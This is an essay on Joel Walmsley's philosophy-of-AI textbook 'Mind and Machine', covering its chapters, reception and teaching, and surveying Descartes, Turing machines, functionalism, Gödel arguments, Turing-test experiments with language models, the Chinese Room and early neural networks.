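# Joel Walmsley's "Mind and Machine" (2012) and its account of the philosophy of AI

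## What the book covers, how it was received and how it is taught

Joel Walmsley's *Mind and Machine* is a textbook on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the study of whether machines could think and what trying to build such machines reveals about human minds. Palgrave Macmillan published the 216-page book in August 2012 in the series Palgrave Philosophy Today. It is intended for advanced students of philosophy of mind, cognitive science and psychology. Most of the book is a survey, but Walmsley also defends the dynamical approach, which describes cognition with equations for how quantities change in real time, as an indispensable addition to the better-known accounts of the mind.

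Walmsley studied psychology, philosophy and physiology at Oxford, took an MA and a PhD in philosophy at Toronto, and joined the philosophy department at University College Cork in Ireland in 2006, according to his university profile. He now heads the department. Before *Mind and Machine*, he wrote one other textbook, *Mind* (2006), with André Kukla, and published papers in 2008 and 2010 on explanation and reduction in dynamical cognitive science. The most partisan chapter of *Mind and Machine* is also on dynamical cognitive science.

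This account of the book is based on its printed table of contents, the publisher's description, Walmsley's papers and a review by Cathal O'Madagain (2014), also titled *Mind and Machine*. Anything not credited to one of these sources is the standard argument on the subject.

### The two questions

The publisher's description of Walmsley's book gives its two central questions as "Could a machine think?" and "Are we such machines?" If the answer to the second is yes, so is the answer to the first, because people think. The reverse does not follow, as the example of Deep Blue shows. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. Someone who counts that as thinking (many would not) can still deny that people are machines of that kind.

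Much also depends on what "machine" means. The philosopher John Searle, probably the best-known critic of the idea that a computer could think just by running the right program, was happy to call the brain a machine. He answered yes to both questions in that loose sense, but no to both if "machine" means "programmed computer". So the word has to be defined before anyone can argue about the questions usefully, and the history in the first chapter leads up to a definition.

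### The seven chapters

Chapter 1, "Historical and Theoretical Background", covers the period from seventeenth-century philosophy to the mathematician Alan Turing and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Chapter 2, "Classical Cognitive Science and 'Good Old Fashioned AI'", is about symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to stored symbols. Its examples are a program that proved theorems in logic, the chess computer Deep Blue, and ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s. In chapter 3, "Gödel, the Turing Test and the Chinese Room", Walmsley discusses Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof, Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation, and John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding Chinese.

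Chapter 4, "Connectionism", introduces the approach of modelling the mind as a network of simple units whose connections change through learning. Its examples include a network that tells mines from rocks, another that learns the past tense of verbs, and network models of schizophrenia. Chapter 5, "Criticisms and Consequences of the Connectionist Approach", covers the disputes over whether such networks give reason to deny that beliefs and desires exist, and whether they can account for how complex thoughts are built from simpler ones.

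Chapter 6, "The Dynamical Approach", is the longest, at 41 pages. It discusses models of finger wagging, walking in artificial insects, and the sorting of things into perceptual categories. Chapter 7, "The Future: Mind and Machine Merged", covers technology as a part of the mind and machines that might surpass the mind. Walmsley ends four of the chapters (1, 2, 4 and 6) with a section on the mind-body problem, or how thought relates to matter, so he asks the same philosophical question about each approach to AI.

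Chapter and page numbers for Walmsley's book differ between sources. The National Library of Ireland's entry lists "From AI to A-Life: Dynamical and Embodied Approaches" as chapter 6, but the Ellibs listing of the e-book counts the introduction as chapter 1, so every later chapter number is one higher. O'Madagain gives the length as 176 pages and quotes a passage on the mind-body problem from page 150. The printed contents place that topic at page 167, so he was probably working from an earlier typesetting of the text.

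### From Descartes to the Turing machine

The rest of chapter 1 answers a challenge set by René Descartes. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he granted that a machine might utter words, and might even cry out when someone touched it in the right place. But he thought it could never arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human can. A second test concerned action. As O'Grady (2022) retells it in *The Spectator*, reason equips even the stupidest person to cope with all the contingencies of life, while no machine could have enough "arrangements" set up in advance to be convincingly versatile. Both tests assume that a mechanism needs a separate part for each thing it does, and that there is no limit to what a person can say or do.

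Meanwhile, others were showing how much a mechanism could do. Thomas Hobbes held that reasoning is a kind of reckoning, the adding and subtracting of ideas. In 1642 Blaise Pascal built a machine that could add and subtract numbers, to help his father with his work as a tax collector. Each digit had its own wheel, and when a wheel turned past nine, a lever moved the next wheel on by one, so the gears did the carrying that a clerk would do in his head. In the 1670s Gottfried Leibniz added multiplication and division with his Stepped Reckoner. Its central part was a drum with nine teeth of different lengths. The position of a sliding gear determined how many teeth it caught, which set how much each turn of the crank added. The user multiplied by turning the crank repeatedly.

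O'Madagain uses a later view of language, Noam Chomsky's, to explain why these calculators matter to the argument with Descartes. Chomsky, a linguist, held that a child acquires a language by applying a set of logical procedures to the speech it hears. Pascal and Leibniz showed that machines made of brass and steel can carry out logical procedures. If Chomsky is right, Descartes had no good reason to say that a machine could never acquire a language.

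That result is weaker than it may sound. It depends on Chomsky's view, which many linguists and psychologists reject, and the calculators are just the sort of machine Descartes had in mind, since each performs only a few fixed operations. Meeting his point about versatility requires a single mechanism with an open-ended repertoire, and nobody had a clear idea of one until Turing described it in 1936.

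Turing wanted to know whether some mechanical procedure could determine, for any mathematical statement, whether it is provable. To show that none can, he first had to define what a mechanical procedure is. He did this with the Turing machine, an abstract device that can carry out any procedure made of finitely many simple mechanical steps. It has a tape as long as the work requires, divided into squares that are each blank or hold one symbol. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol under the head.

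Addition is a simple example, and five rules are enough for it. The input for three plus two is three strokes, a blank and two strokes, and the machine starts in state A on the leftmost stroke.

| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | move right | A |
| A | blank | write a stroke, move right | B |
| B | stroke | move right | B |
| B | blank | move left | C |
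| C | stroke | erase it | stop |

The machine follows a procedure that requires no understanding of numbers: it fills the gap between the two numbers with a stroke, moves to the end and erases the extra stroke, leaving five.

Turing also noticed that a machine's table of rules can itself be written on a tape. He described a universal machine that, given the table of any other Turing machine, does whatever that machine would have done. Its mechanism stays the same whatever table is on the tape. This is the idea behind the programmable computer, and it is the versatile mechanism that Descartes had thought impossible. It did not prove Descartes wrong about conversation, since mechanical steps may not be able to produce sensible talk, but it removed his general reason for thinking that they can't.

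Turing's work also made the old question of whether the mind is a machine more precise. The question had been vague because nobody could say what all machines have in common. After Turing, as O'Madagain puts it, one can ask whether a Turing machine could do anything that the mind can do. The answer would be no if there were one clear case of something that minds do and no Turing machine can, and some philosophers have thought that Gödel's theorem supplies it. A positive answer would not show that the mind works as a Turing machine does. A child and a pocket calculator both get five from three and two, but it does not follow that the child's mind works through the calculator's steps. Matching what minds do therefore bears directly on whether a machine could think, but whether people are such machines also depends on how they do it.

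### Representation, functionalism and multiple realisability

The strokes on the adding machine's tape stand for numbers. Most theories of mind assume that the head similarly contains representations, which are internal states that stand for something outside the system, as a driver's memory of a junction stands for the junction. Classical cognitive science adopted the view that thinking consists of operations on representations, much as the adding machine operates on strokes. The dispute over how far a theory of mind can do without representations runs through the whole book, and O'Madagain finds Walmsley's balanced handling of it particularly helpful. Some enthusiasts for neural networks play down representations, while some of their opponents dismiss any model with no obvious place for representations. Walmsley tries to keep what is right in the representational theory while drawing on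 the newer models.

Turing defined his machine without specifying a material, so the same table of rules could run in gears, valves or silicon. In the 1960s philosophers, most prominently Hilary Putnam, began to think of minds in the same way. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, on this view, is any state that is typically caused by bodily damage and that in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop.

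The main argument for functionalism is an argument against its rival, the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The stock example identifies pain with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. But an octopus or a visitor from another planet might well feel pain without C-fibres. The possibility that one kind of mental state occurs in physically different systems is called multiple realisability. Anyone who insists that pain requires the human kind of tissue is open to a charge that O'Madagain calls "meat-chauvinism". An identity theorist can reply that pain in humans is one physical state and pain in octopuses another. But the theorist must then explain what makes both states pain, and the natural answer is the functionalist's own view that they do the same job.

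Functionalism appeals to supporters of AI because, if material does not matter, being made of silicon does not rule out thinking. However, it does not guarantee that a computer could think, since it leaves open whether running a program is enough to fill the relevant roles. Functionalism can also cause trouble for supporters of AI. O'Madagain's main objection to the dynamical approach is that tying thought to its timing repeats the identity theorist's mistake of tying thought to its material.

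### Minds that spread and machines that improve themselves

Functionalism has a further consequence, which leads to the last chapter. If what matters about a mental state is the job it does and not what it is made of, perhaps its location does not matter either. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argued this with an example that has become standard. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he needs to remember. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, because it is always at hand and he consults it automatically and trusts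 what it contains. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had the belief before he looked, and that part of that belief was in the notebook.

In the best-known reply, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa say the argument confuses a cause with a part, since Otto's mind can depend on the notebook without containing it. They add that ink means something only because people agree that it does, whereas a memory needs no such agreement. Defenders answer that the argument rests on the notebook's role, and that a difference in the ink matters only if it changes that role. The conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts functionalism, so anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to doubt functionalism. Halpin (2022), in *The Co-Evolution of the Extended Mind and the Internet*, applies the argument to a more ordinary example, the smartphone, and holds that people are already cyborgs, even without brain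 implants.

The chapter's other large topic is the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence. The core of the idea is an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, especially Ray Kurzweil, added a forecast that computer hardware would continue to improve exponentially and a hope that people would keep up by merging with their machines.

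Good's argument supports the step from one improvement to the next, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. Progress could level off if each gain in intelligence makes the next harder to find, or if it has to wait for chips and experiments. In late 2026, forecasters still disagree about when, or whether, an intelligence explosion will come.

### Reception

The only scholarly review appears to be O'Madagain's, published in the *International Journal of Philosophical Studies* in 2014. He reviews the book favourably, calling it "challenging and illuminating, whether or not we agree with its final position", and recommends it as an introduction for advanced undergraduate or graduate classes. He describes the first five chapters as largely expository and directs most of his criticism at the sixth, where he is not persuaded that Walmsley escapes the objection about time. He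 does not discuss the seventh. O'Madagain and Walmsley later co-wrote a paper on people's tendency to assume the worst about one another's motives, published in *Psychological Science* in 2020. Its subject is unrelated to the review, but the collaboration is worth knowing about because the book appears to have only one scholarly reviewer.

The publisher's page for Walmsley's book has two further tributes under the heading "Reviews", but they are endorsements printed to sell the book and deserve less weight. Lawrence Shapiro of the University of Wisconsin-Madison calls it a "little gem of an introduction" and commends it as a survey of recent cognitive science. Ronald de Sousa of the University of Toronto, where Walmsley took his doctorate, praises its clarity and thinks it would suit independent readers as well as students. Ordinary readers seem to have liked it too. On Goodreads, 23 of its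 26 ratings are four or five stars, though at least one of those readers read it in Walmsley's own class.

### Teaching

The book is still in use at University College Cork (UCC). UCC's *Third Year Philosophy* (2024) lists it as the 2024–25 textbook for PH3035, Walmsley's third-year module on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, as do *Third Year Philosophy* (2025) and *Third Year Philosophy* (2026) for the following two years. Walmsley is due to teach the module in the second semester of 2026–27. Students write a 2,500-word essay and sit a written exam, each worth half the marks.

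The module has two themes: AI as a branch of cognitive science, and the ethics of present-day AI and machine learning. The questions under the first theme match the book's almost word for word. The second covers responsibility, autonomy, bias and transparency. None of these four topics appears in the book's table of contents, so this theme presumably relies on the additional readings that UCC supplies online. Walmsley's work has also moved toward the ethics of AI, as in his 2021 paper "Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency". He has also taught a more advanced module on the philosophy of AI, PH6061.

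There is little evidence that the book is taught elsewhere. One Goodreads reader wrote in January 2020 that they had to read it for an introductory cognitive science course, but didn't name the university. They thought it was a great introduction and found it more like a story than a textbook of concepts and vocabulary.

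## Symbolic AI and the arguments over whether a machine could think

Symbolic AI began with the observation that computers can work on symbols of any kind, not only numbers. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon turned this into a theory of intelligence. They proposed that a "physical symbol system" has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If they were right, a machine could think, and people are machines of this kind.

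### Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle (1980) gives an example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader knows that he didn't.

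A toy version of such a program (much simpler than Schank's) could store the story as a list of three expressions: ORDERED(man, hamburger), BURNED(hamburger) and STORMED-OUT(man). It also needs two rules:

- If ORDERED(x, y), BURNED(y) and STORMED-OUT(x) are all on the list, add REJECTED(x, y).
- If REJECTED(x, y) is on the list, add DID-NOT-EAT(x, y).

The program matches x with "man" and y with "hamburger", adds REJECTED(man, hamburger) and then DID-NOT-EAT(man, hamburger), and answers "no". It identifies the symbols only by their shape. If a programmer replaced "hamburger" with "squiggle" throughout, every step would work the same way.

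Newell and Simon's definition describes systems like this in general terms. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes that the system can carry out, which is how a stored program works.

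Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. A computer running a payroll is not a counterexample, because nobody has organised it that way. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. This goes well beyond the claim that a computer could simulate a brain, because a simulated brain might contain nothing that stands for a hamburger. They presented the hypothesis as empirical, comparable to the cell doctrine in biology, and accepted that it could be false.

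Newell and Simon had some evidence for their claim. In 1956 they and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They also asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles, and wrote programs whose steps resembled what the people reported. In 1975 nobody else had a comparably specific account of how a physical thing could reason.

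Symbolic programs had difficulty with everyday life. If the man ate half the hamburger before he complained, the toy program still answers that he didn't eat it. A programmer can add a rule for that case, but there will always be another, which is Descartes's point about the contingencies of life. Supporters of symbolic AI took this as a reason to write more and better rules. Hubert Dreyfus, the approach's most persistent critic, thought that everyday know-how does not consist of rules at all. Today's language models easily handle variations on the hamburger story, though nobody wrote them any rules about restaurants. They run on computers, which are physical symbol systems, so they give some support to the claim that such systems are sufficient for intelligence, but much less to the idea that intelligence comes from explicit rules for manipulating meaningful symbols.

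### The argument from Gödel's theorem

O'Madagain describes the topics in the book's third chapter as problems for a Turing machine that is supposed to do what minds do. The most ambitious comes from mathematics. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989, that people can see the truth of something that no machine can prove.

1. A machine that proves mathematical statements follows fixed rules. So there is a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof, that yields exactly the statements the machine can prove.
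2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any such system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence about numbers that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. Call this sentence G.
3. Suppose that the system did contain a proof of G. Checking a proof is a mechanical matter, so the system could also prove that a proof of G exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. It would then contradict itself. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G.
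4. But G is true exactly when there is no proof of it. So G is true, and the machine cannot prove it.
5. A person who follows this reasoning can see that G is true. That person can do something that the machine cannot, and the same goes for any other machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

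The main reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that step 5 assumes that the system is consistent. The reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician may be justifiably confident that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But a system that captured everything a human mathematician can prove would presumably be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it never leads to a contradiction. Even a short list can contain a contradiction that is hard to see. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, published axioms that seemed plainly true to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

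Penrose later tried to repair the argument. Suppose mathematicians knew they were a particular machine and also knew that their methods were sound. They would then know that the machine was consistent, and so that its Gödel sentence G was true, which is impossible if they are that machine. This is a better argument, but it only rules out knowing both things at once, so people could still be machines without knowing which machines they are.

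Turing had considered the mathematical objection in 1950. His short answer was that nobody has shown that the human intellect is free from such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that even if the human mind escaped the particular limit that Gödel found, it would not follow that people can answer every question that defeats a given machine.

AI's mathematical results of 2026 do not settle this dispute. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". The result refutes the view that machines are incapable of original mathematics, but Lucas and Penrose made a different claim, that every machine misses at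 least one truth that people can see. A machine could prove every theorem ever published and still miss one. Their argument breaks down over whether people can know that the system corresponding to their own reasoning is consistent, and the new proof has no bearing on that question.

Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems. A language model that sometimes contradicts itself is not consistent, and apparently human mathematicians aren't either. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that if we expect a machine to be infallible, we can't also expect it to be intelligent.

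### Turing's imitation game

Turing thought that the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, and in 1950 he proposed a game to replace it. In his first version, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and must work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the now standard version, the hidden players are a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person.

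Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *Who are you?* (2026) point out that these figures belong to his prediction about the year 2000 and not to the test itself, though people often treat them as the pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of one contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled 33 per cent of the judges.

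The standard objection is that behaviour is not enough. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse as well as anyone, but hardly anybody would call it intelligent, because it would only be looking things up. Such a machine could never exist, since there are far more possible conversations than atoms to store them in. The example still counts against defining thinking as the ability to converse, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. It is a weaker objection to the claim that conversation is good evidence of thinking. A real machine can't work by looking up whole conversations, so its success must come from something more interesting.

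Walmsley (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Philosophers*, an article for *The European Actuary*, reads Turing in the second way. He writes that we can never be certain that another person or machine is thinking, but that conversation is "like the tip of an iceberg", a generally reliable sign that much more is going on below. He compares it to a 2,500-word student essay, which is evidence that the student has learned much more than it contains. He also states that ChatGPT "can clearly pass the Turing Test" and that the talking machine Descartes thought impossible now exists.

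Walmsley doesn't conclude that ChatGPT thinks, though those two claims together might seem to commit him to it. The article is mainly about cheating, and it doesn't discuss Gödel or Searle. Cheating exposes the weak point of the iceberg comparison. An essay is evidence of learning because students who write their own essays usually learn by doing so. Similarly, talk is evidence of thought in people because the two usually go together, but whether they do in a machine that works quite differently is the point in dispute. Walmsley's teaching seems to allow for this. He had one class run a Turing test on ChatGPT and judge its performance using both Turing's paper and what they knew about how ChatGPT works. That knowledge would be irrelevant if only behaviour counted.

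### The models that passed

In March 2023, the evidence did not yet support Walmsley's claim about ChatGPT. In an early experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, each judge talked to a single partner. According to *Who are you?*, the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people.

Their later experiment, first released in 2025, used Turing's harder three-player arrangement. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would pick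 the machine half the time.

The researchers gave some of the models only brief instructions to pass as human and some background information. They told others to also adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a 1960s conversation program, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
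|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

*How often interrogators picked the machine as the human, over 1,023 games.*

GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than the real people it competed against. Interrogators were right less than 70 per cent of the time overall even when GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had no persona, so both models met the standard in Turing's forecast, about 25 years later than he predicted.

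Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people and 15-minute conversations. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games with the persona. LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

The questions put to the players matter for the iceberg argument. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the original games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had expected them to ask about chess and arithmetic. Not knowing something was among the better signs that a player was human. Some people picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Bergen concludes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". That seems right. A machine that wins by using slang and hiding what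 it knows has shown a kind of social skill, but interrogators who chatted about the weekend learned little about whether it could think.

The need for a persona raised another doubt, because the researchers, not the model, had worked out how to seem human. A more recent test partly removes this doubt. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 games in Finnish in May 2026 with no time limit, and had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions. They expected it to fail, because Finnish is relatively scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But in their final verdicts 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who went by style did worse than chance, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The sample is small, though, and the result is compatible with judges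 being able to pick out the human about two times in three.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle assumed for the sake of argument that a machine could pass Turing's test perfectly. He argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.

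Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and sees the characters as "meaningless squiggles". He also has rules in English for choosing which characters to hand back, based only on the shapes of the characters he is given. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the characters he hands back "answers". He becomes so skilled at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. If they also give him stories and questions in English, he answers those equally well, but he does so because he understands them.

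Searle does everything with the Chinese symbols that a computer running Schank's program would do, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. He takes the argument to cover every possible program, because it doesn't depend on what the rules are. He says a computer has no understanding of the hamburger story, not even a partial one.

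The most popular response is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of the room, which also contains the rules, the stock of symbols and the paper he works on. The whole system understands Chinese, just as a whole person understands English rather than any one brain cell. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

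His critics say that this doesn't follow. If Searle memorised the rules, there might be two sets of mental processes in his head, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, with little connection between them. Asking the English speaker whether anyone in there understands Chinese would then settle nothing. Searle replies that the English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He accuses his critics of assuming that the system understands, but he assumes that it doesn't, and relies on our finding it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could understand a language. The idea that a kilogram and a half of brain tissue could understand one also sounds absurd, but we know that it's true.

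*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) criticises both sides. Supporters of the systems reply have not explained where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it, so Searle can still insist that it isn't "real" understanding. But Searle's story also encourages readers to picture the rulebook as a giant phrasebook. Someone outside could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list all the answers, so the rules must include a general method for multiplying. The room is therefore quite unlike Block's look-up machine. This doesn't refute Searle, who allowed for any rules, but it makes it less obvious that the room lacks understanding.

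Supporters of another response, the robot reply, accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They argue that the symbol for a hamburger would have a meaning for the computer if it were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it used the symbol when it saw a hamburger and could pick one up. Searle first points out that they are giving up strong AI, since they admit that a program needs something added to it. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know that and sees only more squiggles. This answer is open to the same objection as his earlier one, because the man's failure to understand doesn't show that the robot fails to understand.

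Searle held that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of the brain, but he did not claim that only living tissue can think. He never explained what these powers are, so there is no way to tell whether a given machine has them. A functionalist will say that they are just the brain's ability to do what it does, in which case silicon might have them too.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

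A trained language model is still a program, and someone could in principle carry it out by hand. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test, contains 405 billion numbers set by training, and producing a word or part of a word takes roughly two steps of arithmetic for each number. At one step a second, the man in Searle's room would take about 25,000 years per word. He would understand nothing of the conversation, so in this respect Searle's argument is no stronger or weaker than it was in 1980.

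But the rules now differ from those Searle described. The numbers come from training on a vast amount of text, which gives words with related meanings related patterns of numbers. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* recalls the computer scientist Pat Hayes's definition of cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle, and declares the project a success. It claims that the way language models become fluent "fatally undermines" his argument. The patterns are a good reason to deny that the program merely shuffles arbitrary shapes, but the claim goes too far. Searle can still answer that the man doing the arithmetic has no idea what any of the patterns stand for, which returns the argument to the systems reply.

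A more specific objection is that words learned only from other words never get connected to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the same objection to language models. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and starts answering in place of one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

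*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It contrasts language models with people, whose brains contain cells that respond to particular concepts and to relations between them. It concludes that the models cannot tie their words to definite concepts and so do not understand their own conversations.

Unlike Searle's objection, these depend on how a system is built and trained. The 2025 argument is explicitly about current designs and training methods, and Bender and Koller's is about systems that learn from text alone. Many of today's models also learn from images, and some operate computers and see the results, so they have some of the perception and action described in the robot reply. The octopus argument is therefore weaker against them than it was against the models of 2020. Its practical prediction has also fared badly, since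 even models trained almost entirely on text can give sensible advice about sticks and bears. None of this would persuade Searle, because he had already assumed that the machine could give perfect answers and have a camera.

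## Neural networks and the objections to them

The method used to train language models comes from connectionism, which Walmsley covers in two chapters. In symbolic AI, a programmer writes the rules, whereas a connectionist gives a network examples and a procedure for correcting its mistakes.

### How a network learns

A network's units are rough imitations of nerve cells. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that can be positive or negative. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the connection's weight and adds up the results. In the simplest networks, the unit fires (sends out a 1) if the total exceeds a threshold, and otherwise sends out a 0.

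A standard exercise is to build a network that computes exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output, are enough. Both add the inputs. Unit A fires if the sum exceeds 0.5, and unit B fires if it exceeds 1.5. The output unit receives A's signal with a weight of 1 and B's with a weight of −1, and its threshold is 0.5, so it fires only when A fires and B does not.

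| Inputs | Sum | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without hidden units, no choice of weights lets a network compute exclusive-or, which requires the output unit to fire only when exactly one input is 1. Suppose the inputs go straight to the output unit with weights v and w, and its threshold is t. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t can't be below 0. It must fire when only one input is 1, so v and w must each exceed t. But then v + w exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1.

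Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of this and other limits of single-layer networks in 1969. Hidden units were the obvious remedy, but it was hard to see how to train them, because a training example gives the correct output but not the correct activity for the hidden units.

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, gets round this. The weights start at random values. After each example (or batch of examples), the procedure measures the error in the output and works backwards through the network to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and at a learning rate of 0.5 the procedure lowers that weight by 0.1. Backpropagation requires units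 whose output rises smoothly, because a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to a unit that either fires or doesn't.

The mine detector in Walmsley's fourth chapter is an early success of this method. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski turned each sonar echo into 60 numbers and trained networks with up to 24 hidden units to distinguish metal cylinders from rocks. The best networks classified about 90 per cent of new echoes correctly, although nobody had specified how the two differ.

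### The past-tense model

The most disputed network of the period learned the past tense of English verbs. Many children first say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. The usual explanation was that they had learned the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely. In 1986 Rumelhart and James McClelland produced a similar pattern in a network that contained no such rule.

The network was trained to take the sound of a verb and produce the sound of its past tense. It had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. The network began to produce errors like "comed" for verbs it had previously got right, and recovered with further training. It also gave the correct past tense of many verbs it had not been trained on.

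McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, still holds that rules approximately describe the combined effect of many simpler processes. He compares them to the gas laws, which are simple even though the collisions between molecules are not.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long and damaging critique in 1988. They pointed out that the "comed" stage arrived when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added many regular verbs to the network's training, and that children's vocabularies show no such jump. The network also failed on about a third of the regular verbs that were new to it. For "mail" it produced something like "membled", which no child would say. Because it worked only from sound, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense.

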